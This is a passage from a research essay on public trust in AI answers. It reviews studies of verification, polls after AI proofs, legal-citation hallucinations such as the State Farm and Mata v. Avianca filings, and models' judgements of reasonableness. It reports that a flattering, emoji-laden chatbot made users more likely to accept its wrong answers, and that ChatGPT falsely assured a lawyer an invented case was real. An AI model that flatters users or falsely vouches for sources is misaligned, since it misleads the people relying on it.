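A model could instead flag the answers it is unsure about, but this works only if its confidence tracks its accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at various tasks. All of them were overconfident, but most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Such predictions can help a user decide which answers to check first, but not how far to trust the rest. Several leading models also became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks.

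Explanations seem to raise users' confidence in predicting a model's behaviour more than their accuracy. In a small study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a model would answer follow-up questions. When they could read the model's explanation of its earlier answer, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

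Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three aids in a randomised experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw plain advice, a second also saw a reminder to verify it, a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red and pink, and a fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer. The researchers made the LSAT advice wrong half the time.

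| LSAT advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% |

The percentages cover only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. With plain advice, people were barely better than chance at telling good advice from bad. Both highlighting and withholding the answer made them reject more bad advice, but they seemed to reject more good advice too. Only the reminder produced a statistically significant improvement in the ratio of good advice followed to bad (p = 0.04). Bo and colleagues tested three aids in four ways, so one such result could easily turn up by chance.

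No aid clearly improved that ratio for the jars. Withholding the answer mostly led people to ignore the advice, good or bad. Bo and colleagues warn that an aid that works on one task may not work on another.

Of these experiments, only this one tried the same aids on two very different kinds of task, and both tasks had definite answers. The LSAT questions test reasoning and need no knowledge of law, so the result is weak evidence about legal advice. None of the studies tested whether a reminder that helps with checkable questions also helps with uncheckable ones. It might well help less, since "remember to verify" is of little use to someone deciding whether to move a parent into a care home.

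### Who checks

Reminders to check AI output rely on people checking when they can. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people the chance to check a chatbot's answers. Each participant answered six multiple-choice questions with the chatbot's answers already displayed, three of them right and three wrong. Participants could click a button to open a web search or use any other source, including other chatbots. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

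Checking was largely habitual: 82 people consulted ordinary websites on all six questions, while 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right had no measurable effect on whether people looked elsewhere. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, but Yazan and colleagues measured trust at the end, so some people may have lost trust because they had checked and found errors.

Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites didn't predict better answers. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which online sources conflict. For example, they asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The chatbot wrongly answered the *Anopheles* mosquito, when the correct answer was the Champawat tigress, which hunted in Nepal and India. The researchers suspect that people stopped searching once they found one source that agreed with the chatbot. People who tended to consult other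 AI tools answered more accurately, but they chose to do so themselves and may have been better at searching.

The experiment randomly varied the chatbot's tone. Some participants got a warm version that used emojis and called each question amazing. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high for the warm version as for the neutral one. Tone had no clear effect on overall accuracy, and only seven participants mentioned it when explaining how they had decided what to trust.

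Yazan and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), in which people answered medical questions with a chatbot and could consult other sources. Searching the web made them less likely to agree blindly with the chatbot and improved their accuracy, but overall they still did worse than people who had no AI.

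## Whether news of AI breakthroughs raises trust

Most people hear of AI's mathematical successes through headlines about a model solving a famous problem, and very few watch a model work on a theorem or run a proof checker themselves. In most of the experiments described so far, people saw an AI's answers and often learned whether they were right, so the results may not apply to news. Longoni, Cian and Kyung used news stories, but only about failures.

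### AI advances and other scientific advances

For *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) surveyed 1,491 American adults from a nationally representative panel in March and April 2024 and randomly assigned them to two groups. Everyone read three one-paragraph texts from science and news websites, on language, medicine and romantic relationships. The texts described AI advances for one group and scientific advances that didn't involve AI for the other.

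After each text, people rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the statement "I trust this innovation/advance based on the information provided." In all three fields, the people who had read about AI expressed less trust.

| Field | AI text | Other science text | Trust gap, in standard deviations | Chance that a random science reader trusted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do | How babies learn language from rhythm | 0.75 | 72% |
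| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer, tested before human trials | 0.23 | 56% |
| Relationships | Companion chatbots such as Replika | The brain chemistry of romantic love | 1.22 | 87% |

The last column estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person from the science group trusted their text more than a randomly chosen person from the AI group trusted theirs, so 50% would mean no difference. These figures are rough conversions of the gaps and assume that the ratings follow a bell curve.

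These results don't show that news about AI lowers trust in it, because no group answered the questions without reading anything. The paragraph about GPT-4 could have raised people's trust in AI and still left it below their trust in research on babies. Nikolova and Angrisani asked only about the advance in each text, so we can't tell whether reading about the cancer algorithm made anyone more willing to take an AI's legal advice.

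Some of the gap probably comes from the choice of texts. The paragraph on brain chemistry reports a finding about nature, while the one on Replika describes a product that some people use as a romantic partner. A reader could believe everything in the Replika paragraph and still not trust Replika. The gap was smallest between the two medical texts, which were the most alike because both describe a new way to fight cancer.

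Nikolova and Angrisani conclude that people trust AI more in medicine than in the other two fields. But they rescaled the trust ratings separately for each field, so their figures show only that the gap between trust in AI and trust in other science is smaller in medicine. In a later breakdown by sex, that gap came almost entirely from women, while men trusted the cancer algorithm about as much as the mRNA treatment.

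People also rated how afraid and how excited each text made them, how well they understood it and how much it might benefit humanity. These four ratings statistically accounted for about 90% of the trust gap in medicine, where excitement mattered most, 64% in relationships, where perceived benefit mattered most, and 46% in language, where fear mattered most. People gave all the ratings at the same time, so excitement may have produced trust or the reverse. Either way, answers to a general question about trust seem to reflect both whether people believe something works and whether they welcome it.

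### What people think AI is good at

People don't rate AI about equally at everything, as they would if success in one field raised trust in every other. In a 2019 study, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found that people rely less on algorithms for subjective tasks, which depend on intuition or taste, than for objective ones, which have measurable answers. In *Trust in AI Chatbots*, Ramrath, Scharmann and colleagues repeated part of this study with ChatGPT in Germany and analysed the answers of 594 people. Each watched a video of ChatGPT doing one task. The objective tasks were giving driving directions and explaining what prokaryotes are, and the subjective ones were suggesting a birthday present for someone's mother and writing a poem about country life in the style of Goethe.

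The older finding held up only in part. People rated ChatGPT's expertise at 3.66 out of 5 after an objective task and 3.34 after a subjective one, but their trust hardly differed (3.06 and 2.98), and neither did their intention to use it (3.69 and 3.71). Ramrath and colleagues still report a small indirect effect, in which lower perceived expertise leads step by step to a weaker intention to use ChatGPT, but the two groups were about equally willing overall. One possible reason is that people in the video study had just seen ChatGPT write a poem, whereas in 2019 most people had never seen a computer do that. Another is that a bad birthday present does little harm.

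Polls that ask people to compare AI with professionals find much larger differences. The figures below come from two YouGov polls, both titled *Artificial Intelligence*. They overlap on therapy, with similar results. In each, 11% thought AI was better than professionals, while 58% and 53% thought it was worse.

| Task | AI better than professionals | About equal | AI worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 23% | 22% |
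| Creating software | 29% | 24% | 27% |
| Conducting scientific research | 24% | 20% | 39% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 21% | 43% |
| Judging court cases | 14% | 15% | 53% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 12% | 11% | 59% |

This order is close to a ranking by verifiability, with software near the top and ethics at the bottom. Translation is an exception, because people who need a translation usually can't check it. They may have used translation software for years without noticing a serious error, which would make it seem better than it is.

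Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of them in computer science. The students trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising, and least for entertainment and for producing citations. Bouyzourn and Birch conclude that trust depends on whether a task can be verified. High trust in coding fits this conclusion, since a student can run the program, but low trust in citations doesn't, since anyone can look one up. Students probably distrusted the citations because they had looked them up. One postgraduate described searching for ChatGPT's references, finding that they didn't exist, and deciding not to trust it "for more complex situations". Checking an answer lowers trust when the answer is wrong, so verifiable tasks should make trust more accurate, but not always higher.

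That student carried distrust from a task they could check to other tasks. Models now invent references much less often, so the same search today would more likely turn up a real article, and the student might then trust AI more in the complex situations too.

The students who most trusted ChatGPT's citations also trusted it most overall, which Bouyzourn and Birch take as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. It could also mean that only people who trust ChatGPT with everything would trust it with citations. Frequent users trusted it more than infrequent ones (3.43 against 2.85 out of 5), though people who trust a tool also tend to use it more. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT slightly less than the others did. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, however, people who knew more about AI started with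 more optimistic beliefs.

Less research compares professions directly. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) cite a comparison of healthcare, finance and law by Ploug and colleagues, which found that the features of an AI system that matter most for trust differ between the three. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues also ran their own experiments on how patients and students judge experts assisted by AI, using simulated ultrasound scans and academic advising. Participants rated the human expert lower after a mistake that the AI helped to correct, but their trust in the AI changed little. Seeing an AI help correct a professional's error apparently did little to raise trust in it, even in the same field.

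### Reactions to the proofs of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released solutions to hundreds more open problems. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. *After the heroes* (McBurnett 2026) recounts that the Lean community certified it within a day, although no human had read it through.

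Several commentators took the Riemann proof as evidence of very broad ability. Lee Billings argued in Scientific American that the proof's greatest importance lay outside mathematics, in AI's "emerging capacity for profoundly superhuman scientific discoveries". Billings had in mind physics, engineering and other fields that depend on complex mathematics. This is a fairly modest transfer, since a better mathematician would probably help in all of them. Romero (2026) goes further in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, claiming that the proof changes everything, for mathematics and the wider world.

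In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Yates (2026) describes the proof as the moment when people realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. Yates's point is about mathematics, but the study of self-driving cars and the experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that many readers will conclude that AI can also do easier things, such as reading a lease.

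Other writers argued that the proof tells us little about fields without a proof checker. Neuroskeptic (2026), in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, a post by a neuroscientist, expects quick gains in physics but not directly in biology or the social sciences, where a lack of mathematical proofs is almost never what holds researchers back. It also points out that the published proof contains only the ideas that passed Lean's checks, and that a vast number of others must have failed. Suppose each attempt at some step has a 1% chance of being right. After 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is

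$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 0.95$$

and Lean will identify it. So news of a proof reveals very little about how often the model is right, and legal advice comes with no such filter.

Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) places fields on a scale from deductive to inductive. Pure mathematics and theoretical computer science, which rely on deduction alone, are the most exposed to AI. Physics is partly protected because experiments must decide between theories, and fields that rely more on evidence are better protected. The article mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. The scale works well for discoveries but less well for everyday questions. A tenant, for example, usually wants someone to apply existing law correctly, which needs no experiment.

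Collins, a sociologist of science, made a deeper objection in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, a few days after the Navier–Stokes proof. Computers can surpass people in what Collins calls closed spaces, such as chess, mathematics or a set of clean data, where everyone already agrees on the rules and what the objects are. But much of science consists of reaching that agreement. In the 1980s, for example, people claimed that a program called BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to decide which observations to count and which to treat as noise. Collins thinks people learn to make such decisions by belonging to a community, which a language model can only imitate.

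History and policy look more like Kepler's problem than like chess, since historians and economists constantly argue about what counts as evidence. But Collins also says that language models are astonishingly good at imitating members of a community, and most people who consult a chatbot want the answer a competent member would give, not a new discovery. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt AI at the frontier of these fields, but a much weaker reason to doubt it on standard questions.

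Three days after the Riemann announcement, Silber suggested in *Politics Is Harder Than Math* that ambiguous questions and tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words, might stay hard for AI. Silber's example is finding an efficient way home through half-familiar streets after a road closure, without being able to describe the route in advance. The point about ambiguity is stronger, because a proof checker can only check an exact statement. It is less clear that tacit knowledge will stay hard for AI, since neural networks also learn a great deal that nobody can write down as rules.

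De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight they can share, and that the AI's Riemann proof doesn't. Even if they are right, that affects how much mathematicians should value the proof, not how far a user should trust Claude on other subjects.

### Polls before and after the proofs

Commentators are a small and unusual group, so their reactions can't show what the public concluded. General polls give little sign that progress in AI has made people feel better about it. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five random-sample surveys, all from before the Riemann proof. In each one, more people were negative than positive about AI. In a Pew survey from June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, or more than five to one. In 2021,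 when models were far weaker, the ratio was about two to one.

These polls don't measure how accurate people think AI is. People can fear AI because they think it is very competent. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and few of them can expect it to be incompetent. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, which is different from trust in AI's accuracy.

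Two pollsters repeated a question around the time of the Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI published on September 8.

| Poll | Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Will AI do more good or more harm in your daily life? | March: 34% good, 55% harm | Published September 30: 34% good, 53% harm |
| Navigator Research | Is your view of AI favourable? | September: 42% favourable, 51% unfavourable | October 1–5: 46% favourable, 45% unfavourable |

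Quinnipiac found almost no change. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found a large shift for one month, with the lead of favourable over unfavourable views rising by 10 points overall and 16 points among Republicans. President Trump had hosted a summit of AI companies a few weeks earlier, which explains the larger rise among Republicans much better than news of a theorem about fluids does. In the same period, several AI leaders called for slower development and the press reported on AI's dangers. An Economist/YouGov poll taken on September 18–21, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found both hope and growing worry.

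The Riemann proof is too recent for much polling. The day after the announcement, YouGov asked in *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) whether AI would solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't. The answers could show that the news reached people, but not that it changed their trust in AI on other subjects. YouGov has a more useful baseline from the summer, when it found that 33% of Americans thought AI could think better than the average person, 29% worse and 25% about the same. Pollsters don't seem to have asked since the proof whether people trust AI's legal, historical or moral answers more than before.

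Such a poll could easily miss a real effect, because polls of about 1,000 people are too small to reliably detect a change of a few points. If it did find a rise, the proof would be only one possible cause. For example, Anthropic first sold shares to the public the day before the announcement, and the price soon began to fall.

Comparing people who had heard about the proof with people who hadn't wouldn't solve this problem, because people who follow the news differ from people who don't. In Navigator's October poll, 71% of active news consumers were hearing negative stories about AI, compared with 60% of passive ones. Pollsters who were interviewing people that week could do better by comparing those they reached just before the announcement with those they reached just after. Hardly anyone expected the proof, so the two groups should be similar apart from the news, although this comparison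 still couldn't separate the effect of the proof from that of the share sale.

Researchers could separate the two by giving a random half of their participants a story about the Riemann proof before asking everyone how much they trust a model's legal advice. This would measure only the effect of reading one story. People who follow the news have seen many such stories since September, and it may be hard to find participants who haven't already formed a view.

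## Law: invented citations and unsupported claims

The law has the best public record of people trusting AI too much, because judges write decisions about lawyers who file invented cases. Verifiability can also vary widely within a single legal answer. One sentence of a chatbot's advice may take a minute to check, while the next may make a claim that appeal judges would disagree about.

### Four ways to be wrong

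Suppose someone asks a chatbot in 2026 whether a new state restriction on abortion is constitutional. It replies that under *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* the restriction is invalid if it places an undue burden on women. *Casey* is a real Supreme Court decision that set this test, but the answer is wrong because the Court overruled *Casey* in 2022.

Checking whether a cited case exists is simple. An American citation such as "965 F.2d 962" gives the volume, the series of law reports and the page. The AI agents in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a test of automatic citation checking, look up each citation in CourtListener, a free database of court decisions, then open the decision and search it for any quoted words. Small errors can complicate the check. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) gives the example of a Kentucky case cited as 972 S.W.2d 485 instead of 973 S.W.2d 485, so the case is real but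 the citation leads somewhere else.

Checking whether a case is still good law is harder than checking that it exists, because it depends on later decisions. Lawyers pay for services such as Westlaw and LexisNexis partly because they flag later decisions that overruled or criticised a case. Most people who ask a chatbot for legal help don't have a subscription.

To check whether a case supports a claim, someone has to read the decision and judge whether its reasoning covers the situation at hand. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a lawyer had used AI to revise a brief and the other side found invented quotations in it. The lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

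Nobody can check what a court will decide until it decides, and most disputes settle before that.

### The right rule for the wrong party

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, argue that tests of legal AI focus too much on whether sources exist. They propose testing whether an authority, such as a statute or a decision, warrants a claim in a given legal context, which includes the place, the date and the stage of the case. A claim has warrant if the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current, and has the legal status that the answer gives it. For instance, a dissenting opinion can't warrant a statement about what the law is.

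In their main example, a user who lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs on May 1, 2026, asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. The user has until June 30, because Rule 4(a)(1)(B) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A plausible but wrong answer is yes, under Rule 4(a)(1)(A), a real rule that gives 30 days for appeals in civil cases.

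The answer does well on the usual tests because it cites a real source on the right topic and describes it accurately. It fails only the test for warrant, because the rule doesn't apply to this user. If the opponent had been a private company, the same answer would have been correct.

This particular mistake does no harm to someone who appeals early, but someone who asks in mid-June would give up a right they still have. The opposite mistake, telling the loser of a private case that there are 60 days, could cost them the appeal. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore weight each claim by the harm it could do if it were wrong:

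$$\text{weighted error}=\frac{\sum_c w(c)\,u(c)}{\sum_c w(c)}$$

Here w is the weight of claim c, and u is 1 if the claim is unsupported, too broad or inapplicable and 0 if it is sound. Suppose an answer makes three correct background statements with a weight of 1 each and states one wrong deadline with a weight of 5. Its unweighted error rate is 25%, but its weighted error rate is 5/8, or 63%.

Taranukhin and Shwartz tried their labels on six questions with three answers each. Five of the six answers that stated a default rule lacked warrant, although all six cited or relied on real sources on the right topic. The two researchers also marked down all six answers that refused to help, because each withheld something useful that the law clearly supports. They wrote every answer themselves to produce these contrasts, so the exercise shows that the labels can separate these failures, but not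 how often chatbots make them.

### Models as citation checkers

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) measured how well models detect citations that don't support the claim. Verma took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and corrupted some of them by swapping in a different case or changing only the page number. Verma then gave fourteen model set-ups the paragraph and the text of the cited page or case, and had them classify whether the citation was on point.

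When Verma substituted an unrelated case, the models detected 93% to 100% of the errors. When only the page was wrong, they detected 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They tended to accept a page that discussed the right subject even if it didn't support the claim. GPT-5.4 did better when it reasoned at length first, but still missed 40% of the wrong pages in opinions.

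GPT-5.4 also raised false alarms, rejecting 13% of the valid citations in the same test. If a lawyer gave it an opinion-like document with 40 citations, four of them to the wrong page, it would raise about seven warnings, around five of them false, and miss one or two of the bad citations. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only 4% of valid citations but caught just 37% of the wrong-page citations.

A wrong page number is often harmless because the support may be a few pages away, so these figures are a better measure of checking skill than of legal danger. In a small sample, three legal analysts disagreed with 12% to 16% of Verma's labels, so even a perfect checker might not score 100%. Newer models probably do better, but a program that reliably confirms that a case exists may still be a poor judge of whether the case supports the claim it is cited for.

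### The State Farm filings

In 2020 a fire made Fa'alagilagi Meni-Siliga's home in Carson, California, uninhabitable, and a storm damaged it again during the repairs. She sued the contractor, the insurer State Farm and others in 2024. According to CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026), she wrote that delays in getting State Farm's approval had left the work unfinished, and that she and her husband had spent their savings, gone bankrupt and lost the house. State Farm blamed the contractor, the public adjuster and Meni-Siliga, and argued that she had sued too late.

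Her lawyer, Eric Khodadian, found that State Farm's motions contained cases, quotations and holdings that didn't exist, and raised this at a court conference on August 7, 2026. State Farm's lead trial counsel, Kenneth Katel of Musick, Peeler & Garrett, apologised to the court and to Meni-Siliga. He told the court that he hadn't known about the AI, and that his co-counsel, Jacquelene Robinson, had told him she used it to help prepare some of the filings.

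Robinson confirmed that eight filings contained seven citations to cases that didn't exist, along with some wrong case names and quotations that weren't in the decisions cited. She had used Irys, an AI tool for lawyers, and said she had mistakenly thought it was tied to her firm's Westlaw subscription and "performed an internal cite check". The firm filed corrected versions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1658* (2026). Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* reports that a judge later ordered one of State Farm's attorneys to pay $999.99. A $1,000 sanction would have required the court to notify the State Bar of California.

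If Robinson's account is accurate, she was mistaken about the checker more than about the model. She thought a program had already checked the citations, but none had, so those that reached the court were only as accurate as the model. Brinsa notes in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that Irys's current documentation describes a CourtListener search and a separate Cite Check function, and that the company advertises the product as an alternative to Westlaw. A working check may therefore have been available, though the documentation doesn't establish which features Robinson had at the time.

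The precedent for such cases is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge sanctioned them in June 2023. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had replied that the case was real and available on Westlaw. In both incidents, a lawyer relied on a connection to Westlaw that didn't exist.

Older habits may also explain why nobody checked the citations. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in a column that ArcaMax syndicated, recalls that lawyers used to expect opponents to spin or misquote a case, but that citing one that didn't exist was "basically unheard of". A citation used to be decent evidence that somebody had found the case, but a citation that a model makes up looks the same.

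### What the trackers count

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It listed 116 cases in May 2025, when Willison wrote about it, and about 712 that December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). On October 10, 2026, it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). Willison had hoped in 2023 that the publicity around *Mata* would stop other lawyers from making the same mistake.

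These are counts of decisions, not error rates. Charlotin warns, in a description reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, that the database leaves out the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations. A case enters it only if somebody notices the problem and a judge writes about it. Nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble, and the total could rise even as the tools improve. For example, if the chance of an invented citation fell by four fifths while AI-assisted filings grew tenfold, bad filings would still double. Models now invent references much less often than they did in 2023.

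The trackers also overrepresent errors that are easy to prove. It takes minutes to confirm that a case doesn't exist, but the two sides can argue over whether a real case supports a claim. Judges do catch some unsupported claims. Charlotin's entry for *Munir*, a British immigration decision of November 2025, lists one fabricated case and four misrepresented ones. But an opponent who is busy or has no lawyer will probably miss more misrepresented cases than fabricated ones.

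About 60% of the people in Charlotin's data represented themselves and 40% were attorneys, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), the British barrister Matthew Lee classifies 64 of 100 British entries as involving self-represented people and 18 as involving lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Some of the entries are suspected or disputed cases, and Lee cautions that the split doesn't show which group makes more mistakes, since the number of filings from each is unknown.

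### Error rates of legal tools

Two Stanford studies shaped most of the early discussion. Dahl and colleagues (2024) found that general chatbots gave false answers to specific, verifiable questions about federal court cases between 58% and 88% of the time. Magesh and colleagues (2025) then tested commercial research tools that search a legal database before they answer. These tools gave answers that were wrong or cited sources that didn't support them between 17% and 33% of the time, with Westlaw's AI research tool at the upper end. So a real connection to Westlaw's AI would not have made Robinson's filings safe, although an ordinary Westlaw search would have shown that the cases were missing.

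Those results are now mainly of historical interest because the models behind them are several generations old. Comparable figures for tools on sale in late 2026 are hard to find, and Verma's results cover only citation checking.

Even a very low rate of invented citations matters over a whole brief. If a tool invents 1% of its citations, a brief with 30 of them has about a 26% chance of containing at least one invented case. A lawyer who never checks will therefore avoid the problem about three times in four, and may wrongly conclude that checking is unnecessary. This mistake is easier to make with a better tool, because at a rate of 0.1%, about 97 such briefs in 100 would contain no invented cases.

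### Advice from a chatbot or a lawyer

In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), Schneiders and colleagues ran three experiments in Britain, with 288 people in total, to test whether people prefer a model's legal advice to a lawyer's. In the first, 100 participants read advice on traffic, planning and property law, some written by GPT-4o and some by British lawyers. They rated how willing they were to act on it on a scale from 1 to 9. Only half of them knew who had written what.

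Participants who didn't know the source were more willing to act on the model's advice, and this result was repeated in the second experiment. Those who knew the source were about equally willing to follow either. In the third experiment, people could tell the two kinds of text apart somewhat better than chance.

These results count against trust transfer as the explanation, at least here. People who didn't know that a model wrote the advice couldn't have been crediting it for a model's other successes, so their preference must have come from the text, perhaps from its confident tone or wording. The preference disappeared when people learned the source, whereas a good reputation for AI would be expected to strengthen it. That reputation may have improved since 2024, and the experiments measured willingness to act on the advice, not whether it was right.

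Surveys also find that people are wary of legal AI. For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of 488 Germans about a chatbot that answers legal questions and an AI that proposes how to settle a dispute. They conclude that citizens can name a broad range of risks and benefits for both and weigh them in complex ways. They also cite earlier surveys from Germany and the Netherlands that found low approval for AI in the legal system. The EU's AI Act classifies settling disputes as a high-risk use but not giving legal information, although a wrong deadline from a chatbot can end a case before a judge sees it.

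People can be wary of AI in court and still rely on it at home. Taranukhin and Shwartz cite a 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which found that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their civil legal problems. Many of them must choose between a chatbot and guesswork. Someone who asks a chatbot how to answer an eviction notice may know that it makes mistakes and still be right to ask. They would be deferring too much if they skipped a check they could make, such as calling the court clerk about the deadline.

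### What counts as reasonable

Much of the law depends on whether someone behaved reasonably, which cannot be looked up in a database. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) gave 25 such questions to 500 American adults recruited online and to 26 models from six companies. Each answer was a number, such as the hours of notice a landlord should give before entering a home. About half of the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the others gave the amount they considered ideal. Each model answered every question 20 times.

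The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human ones. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) had found something similar by repeating three published studies of lay judgement with models. So models seem to predict fairly well what ordinary people find reasonable, even though no checker could have rewarded them for it. This counts against the view that models must lack skill wherever their answers can't be verified.

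On some questions the typical answers differed a good deal. These are the medians:

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a typical traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before deportation | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
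| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues describe this as a lean towards the government and, more tentatively, towards corporations. Some of the lean may come from legal knowledge. American immigration law gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order, so the models may have recalled the statute while the participants relied on their own sense of fairness. The models' answer is more useful to someone who wants to know what the government may do, but it would be a poor substitute for a jury's, because a jury's job is to supply the sense of fairness.

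The models also agreed with each other much more than people did. Almost all gave landlords 24 hours, a figure found in several states' laws. For a permit to demonstrate in a park, the typical person's answer was $75 away from the human median, while most models said $50. Patel and colleagues see a risk that models turn a flexible standard into a fixed rule. Someone deciding whether to settle a lawsuit needs to know how widely jurors might disagree, and asking five chatbots would give a false impression of consensus.

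Across all 25 questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of men, white people, people over 44 and graduates. But the study made the models answer with only a number, which is not how most people use them. Models that set out arguments on both sides might show more of the disagreement.

### Where the trust came from

ChatGPT was bad at arithmetic when the lawyers in *Mata* used it, and no model had yet proved anything of note, so their trust can't have carried over from mathematics. By 2026 such a transfer is at least possible, but the accounts lawyers have given courts suggest more ordinary causes.

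The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hallucinated Citations Created When Using Generative AI* (2025) describes a lawyer who did the research on Westlaw and then used Microsoft's Copilot to fix the grammar and polish the sentences. That lawyer wasn't relying on AI for law. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer sent co-counsel at another firm an outline that AI had helped to write. The second firm put it into a brief and nobody checked the citations, according to Plaintiff Magazine's *AI in the courts*. The special master imposed a $31,100 sanction. The second firm trusted a colleague, much as Katel did. Robinson trusted a specialised legal product with little or no mathematical record because she thought Westlaw was behind it.

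Robinson's account describes a transfer of trust, though between products rather than subjects. She had come to trust Westlaw's citations, and she extended that trust to a tool that seemed to be part of the same system. Brinsa suggests that people can transfer trust this way without consciously deciding to.

These accounts are weak evidence about motives, since a lawyer facing a sanction has good reason to describe an innocent misunderstanding. Few would tell a judge that they skipped the check because they were in a hurry, and fewer still that an AI's proof had impressed them. People also may not know why they trust something. But haste and a fluent draft are enough to explain the known incidents, without assuming that the lawyers trusted the AI because it had succeeded at other tasks.

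Filing the seven cases unchecked showed excessive trust. Looking them up takes less than an hour, and lawyers have a professional duty to do it, so no plausible accuracy rate would have justified skipping the check. Excessive trust is harder to identify with unsupported claims, because checking one can mean reading the whole decision, and nobody has measured how often users skip that check.

Charlotin's table has a column for the AI tool, so researchers could check whether the incidents have shifted towards the models with the most famous proofs. But without figures for how many people use each model for legal work, the results would mostly reflect each model's popularity.

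## History: facts on record and interpretation

Unlike a lawyer who files an invented case, someone who asks a chatbot about the past usually has no opponent with good reason to check the answer. Much of what people want to know about the past also isn't written down anywhere.

### Was the party necessary?

In 1944 the newspaper editor John McCray helped found the Progressive Democratic Party in South Carolina, where the regular Democratic Party shut Black voters out of its primaries. In *Lighthouse*, Aydin, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked three history graduate students whether McCray had needed to organise the new party.

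Much of the answer is on record. Anyone can look up the year, the founders and the Supreme Court's ruling against all-white primaries in *Smith v. Allwright*, also from 1944. Documents also show that South Carolina's Democrats kept excluding Black voters by running the party as a private club, and that *Elmore v. Rice* successfully challenged this.

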